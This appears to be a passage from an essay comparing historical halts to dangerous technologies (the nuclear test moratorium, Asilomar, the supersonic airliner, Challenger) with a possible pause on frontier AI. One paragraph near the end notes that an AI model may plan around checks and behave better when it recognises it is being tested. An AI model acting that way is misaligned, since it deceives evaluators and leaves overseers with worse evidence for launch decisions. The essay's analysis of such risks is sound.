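By 1958 fallout from nuclear tests was turning up in milk, and people in many countries were protesting. The Soviet Union had just finished a large series of tests when it announced in March that it would stop testing. That summer experts from East and West met in Geneva and agreed that a worldwide network of monitoring stations could detect most explosions. President Eisenhower then offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, while diplomats negotiated a treaty.

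Both sides hurried to test before the deadline. The United States set off 37 explosions in seven weeks, and the Soviet Union fired two more in the first days of November. Then both countries stopped testing, as did Britain, the only other country with nuclear weapons at the time.

The moratorium held for almost three years with little to support it. Each government had just learned a good deal from its last tests and could wait to run more. Neither Eisenhower nor the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted the blame for bringing back fallout, and each knew that the other would resume at once if he did. Each side could also detect any sizeable explosion in the open air. Small underground tests were harder to identify because they could look like earthquakes on instruments, and the treaty talks stalled over how many suspicious tremors each side could send inspectors to examine.

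Preparations for nuclear war continued. The American stockpile roughly tripled between 1958 and 1961, because factories could produce proven designs without further tests. Los Alamos also ran a few dozen secret experiments in which the nuclear part of the explosion released less energy than a pound of TNT. Eisenhower's advisers decided these did not count as tests.

The moratorium on nuclear testing ended in stages. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. France, which had never joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960. That May the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane, and a summit meeting collapsed. The two governments were in a dangerous dispute over Berlin when the Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would test again. It began two days later and carried out more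 than 50 tests by early November, including the largest explosion ever made. A series on that scale takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have been getting ready while their diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva.

American weapons laboratories were less ready. They resumed underground tests within two weeks but did not begin a new series in the atmosphere until the following April. President Kennedy said that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. In 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' tests without on-site inspections. Underground tests continued for more than 25 years.

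### Biologists wait for rules

In 1973 researchers in California showed that they could cut genes from one organism and insert them into bacteria, which then copied them. Other biologists soon wondered what would happen if a common gut bacterium carrying a gene for a toxin, or one from a cancer virus, escaped from a lab. In July 1974 eleven leading researchers, headed by Paul Berg of Stanford, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until they understood the risks better, though the group had no power to enforce the request.

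Scientists almost everywhere seem to have obeyed the request, for about seven months. It helped that the request was narrow, so people could get on with other work, and that it came from the researchers who stood to gain most from continuing. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide what to do next. Many arrived hoping for few restrictions, but rules became more attractive after lawyers told them they might be personally liable for an accident. They agreed to let most experiments resume, with stricter precautions for the more dangerous ones, and to keep postponing a few. Researchers would use sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside.

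In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the biological research in the United States, turned these ideas into binding conditions for its grants. Private companies could choose whether to follow them. In July the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered a temporary halt to the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. It then appointed a panel of residents, who recommended letting the work proceed with extra safeguards.

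No known epidemic or serious accident has come from such experiments, and the institutes relaxed their rules within a few years. The precautions may have worked, the danger may have been small from the start, or some of both. Not everyone followed the rules. In early 1977, a San Francisco team trying to make insulin used a gene carrier that the institutes had not yet certified, and the public found out only months later.

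The Soviet government was a much larger exception, though this took longer to discover. In the same years it was setting up Biopreparat, a secret organisation that would use the new methods to develop biological weapons. Asilomar's organisers had deliberately left weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended the meeting, but nobody there could have known from their conduct what their government was planning.

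### Congress stops an airliner

President Kennedy launched the American supersonic transport programme in 1963, a few months after Britain and France had agreed to build Concorde. The government would pay most of the development costs and Boeing would build the aircraft, which was to be bigger and faster than Concorde. Doubts were growing by 1969, because people under the flight path would hear a sonic boom, some scientists feared damage to the upper atmosphere, and economists asked why taxpayers should pay for an aeroplane that private investors would not fund. President Nixon appointed a review committee, which was mostly against the project, but he went ahead anyway and at first kept its findings from the public.

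Congress controlled the money, however. In March 1971 the House voted 217 to 203 to end the funding, and the Senate followed by 51 to 46. Supporters had warned that the country would lose thousands of jobs and leave the market to Europe, and that the government had already spent more than $800 million. In May the House narrowly voted to revive the project, but two months of stopping had made it much harder to resume. Boeing said that starting again would cost at least another $500 million, and the Senate ended the project permanently.

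The rival programs continued after the vote. Concorde and a Soviet supersonic airliner had already flown. British ministers had tried to get out of Concorde in 1964, but the treaty with France had no exit clause, and their lawyers warned that France could sue. Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. Airlines flew only 14 of them, and the British and French governments never recovered the development costs. The Soviet aircraft carried passengers for less than a year. The United States, having dropped its own airliner, also hurt Concorde's prospects in 1973 by banning civil supersonic flight over its land, which took away most of the routes on which Concorde might have covered its costs. The American decision not to build a supersonic airliner has held for more than fifty years, though new companies are trying again, and in 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban.

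### The night before Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber seals kept hot gas from escaping through the joints of each booster, and the engineers expected the seals to be at about −2°C. The coldest earlier launch had been at 12°C, and gas had leaked past a seal on that flight. The engineers recommended waiting until it was at least 12°C.

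On the telephone, one NASA manager said he was appalled by the recommendation, and another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes alone and took about thirty. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided without the engineers and told NASA it could launch. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval, so a manager in Utah signed it. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died.

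Normally a contractor had to prove that its part was ready to fly. The head of engineering later told investigators that he and his colleagues had instead found themselves trying to prove that the seals would fail, which they could not do. Nobody had announced this change in the burden of proof, but it settled the argument, because with so little experience of cold launches, whichever side had to prove its case was likely to lose.

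The engineers also had better evidence than they presented. They mainly compared flights on which seals had suffered damage, and among those the pattern was weak, because one had launched on a warm day. The presidential commission that investigated the accident later looked at all the flights. Three of the 20 launched at 19°C or above had damaged seals, as did all four of the colder ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of 24 flights would all be among the seven with damage is

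C(7,4) / C(24,4) = 35 / 10,626,

or about one in 300. The engineers could have done this sum that evening with the data they had.

The commission also found that the officials with the final say on the launch never heard about Thiokol's first recommendation. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who spent years studying the records, puts less blame on the pressure that night. In her view, engineers and managers had gradually come to accept damaged seals as normal because every earlier flight with damage had come back safely. The two explanations are compatible, because a manager who has seen the same warning sign before several safe landings will ask for more proof the next time someone objects.

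### The six side by side

| Case | Who could refuse | What rivals were doing | Could others check a refusal? | Already spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1944–45 | The president; a scientist could only leave | Germany had no serious bomb project | No, the whole project was secret | Most of $1.9 billion |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | The president | The Soviet Union was working on one | A refusal to test, yes; a refusal to design, no | Little |
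| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | Each government, for itself | France prepared and tested its own bomb | In the open air, yes; small tests underground, often not | Vast sums on weapons, but stopping tests saved them |
| Gene splicing, 1974–76 | Each laboratory, then those who paid for it | Most laboratories also waited; a secret Soviet programme did not | Only partly, mostly through publications | Very little |
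| Supersonic airliner, 1971 | Congress | Two rival aircraft were already flying | Yes | More than $800 million |
| Challenger, 1986 | Managers at Thiokol and NASA | Nothing that mattered that night | Yes, at once | Billions on the shuttle, but a delay was cheap |

Past spending only partly explains these decisions. Congress gave up an aircraft that had cost more than $800 million, while NASA went ahead even though waiting for warmer weather would have delayed the launch by a few days at most. Little money had gone into the hydrogen bomb by January 1950. At Los Alamos the spending probably mattered, but so did the war with Japan, and nobody can separate their effects from the records. The trillions that AI companies have committed to data centres are therefore a reason to expect resistance to a halt, but they don't prove that nobody can order one.

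It seems to matter more whether the person who can refuse also runs the project. The members of Congress who stopped the airliner did not work for Boeing. Eisenhower suspended tests over the objections of some of his leading weapons scientists. The biologists are the exception, since they stopped their own work. But they asked for a short delay, and the lasting rules came from the agency that paid them. The AI companies' training pauses of 2026 are closer to the biologists' letter than to the vote in Congress, but no agency pays for the companies' research.

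People also misjudged their rivals in different ways. The Allies raced against a German project that barely existed. Supporters of the American airliner had a real rival but were wrong about what it would win. Truman was right that the Soviet Union could build a hydrogen bomb, but he treated that as settling the matter when he could also have asked how much harm a delay would do. There is little doubt that AI companies have real rivals, because several are within months of one another. What the winner would gain and how long its advantage would last deserve more attention than they usually get.

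The two superpowers showed the most restraint over nuclear weapons where others could see it. They stopped the explosions that instruments could detect, but continued the design work, stockpiling and tiny experiments that instruments couldn't. Training an AI model is more like designing a bomb than exploding one, because it leaves no fallout and outsiders who can see that a data centre is busy can't tell what it is computing. An agreement that bans only what outsiders can see may push the work into forms they can't see, as happened when nuclear tests moved underground.

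York also thought that American restraint would have slowed the Soviet Union, because Soviet designers learned from the 1952 explosion that a much better kind of bomb was possible. AI developers similarly learn from seeing what a rival's model can do, so a company that holds back a new method and does not advertise the result may delay its competitors as well as itself. This works less well if the competitors are already trying the same thing.

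### Where AI is different

Three governments could stop all nuclear tests in 1958, and a fourth country was enough to weaken the arrangement. A halt to frontier AI would require agreement from about half a dozen American companies and several Chinese ones, as well as both governments. The biologists had more laboratories to persuade, but most depended on a few public funders and wanted the respect of the people who had signed the letter. Chinese AI companies don't have these reasons to listen to Amodei or Altman.

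Money is probably the largest difference. Gene splicing had no products in 1974. Genentech, the first well-known company in the field, opened in 1976, and its insulin reached patients in 1982. By then the rules existed and were already getting looser. The airliner couldn't attract enough private money, so it needed public money, which Congress could refuse. AI companies sell to hundreds of millions of people and raise most of their funds from investors, so a legislature can't stop them by withholding money. It has to forbid something, which is much harder.

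AI also advances faster than the earlier technologies did. Concorde took more than 13 years from treaty to passenger service. The debate over the hydrogen bomb, which its participants thought rushed, lasted just over four months from Truman's announcement of the Soviet test to his decision. The length of task that the best AI models can handle now doubles in less time than that, about every 110 days. If one country stopped for 1,033 days, as long as the test moratorium lasted, and a rival kept up the current pace, the rival's models would handle tasks about 670 times as long by the end (2^(1033/110)). Nobody knows whether the trend would continue for three years, but a side that discovered cheating late would be much further behind than the Americans were in 1961.

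Published AI models are easier to copy than bombs, aircraft or engineered bacteria. A government that stole a bomb design would still need uranium or plutonium and the factories to produce it, and an aircraft needs an assembly line. Engineered bacteria are closer to AI, since they multiply by themselves and a researcher can post them in a small tube, but the recipient still needs a laboratory and skilled staff. Running published model weights takes only a download and some rented computers. After publication, no vote or treaty can have the effect that the Senate's vote had on Boeing, because nobody would have to pay to develop the model again.

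Rosenbacke and colleagues grant that every older safeguard on their list was built for something slower, mostly inside one country, and for harm that people could usually undo. They also grant that an AI system may be able to understand a check and plan around it, a problem that did not arise in any of the six cases. An AI model may behave better when it recognises a test, which Thiokol's rubber seals could not do, so the people deciding whether to launch it could have worse evidence than Thiokol's engineers had.

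### Why six cases give no base rate

We can't estimate how often people refuse from three stops in six cases, because the cases weren't chosen at random. A writer who wanted a more hopeful list could replace Los Alamos with the American nuclear-powered bomber, which Kennedy cancelled in 1961 after the government had spent about $1 billion on it. Even in a random sample of six, three stops would give a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 88% for the true rate.

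These six decisions are not a random sample, because historians write about decisions that left papers, witnesses and consequences. An official who reads a proposal, thinks it unwise and shelves it has refused it, but nobody will hold an inquiry into that decision. Suppose governments and companies consider 100 dangerous technologies, drop 60 early and go ahead with 40. If historians can document one in 20 of the dropped technologies and half of the others, their books will contain three refusals and 20 decisions to proceed. A reader would conclude that people refuse 13% of the time, when the true figure is 60%.

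The error can also run the other way, making decisions to stop look more common than they are. Asilomar is famous because it was unusual, and scientists like to tell the story. Nobody keeps a list of the laboratories that worried briefly about an experiment and did it anyway. The count also depends on what we treat as one decision. Boeing's airliner could count as one refusal in 1971 or as eight years of approvals followed by a refusal. The shuttle flew 24 times before Challenger's last launch, and each of those flights could count as a decision to go ahead.

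The witnesses' accounts also have limits. Rotblat and Wilson were describing events from about four decades earlier, after both had spent much of their lives thinking about what they ought to have done. Soviet records are thinner than American ones for all the nuclear cases, so we know about each decision mostly from the American side. Historians of the AI pauses may be unable to read the millions of internal messages that exist.
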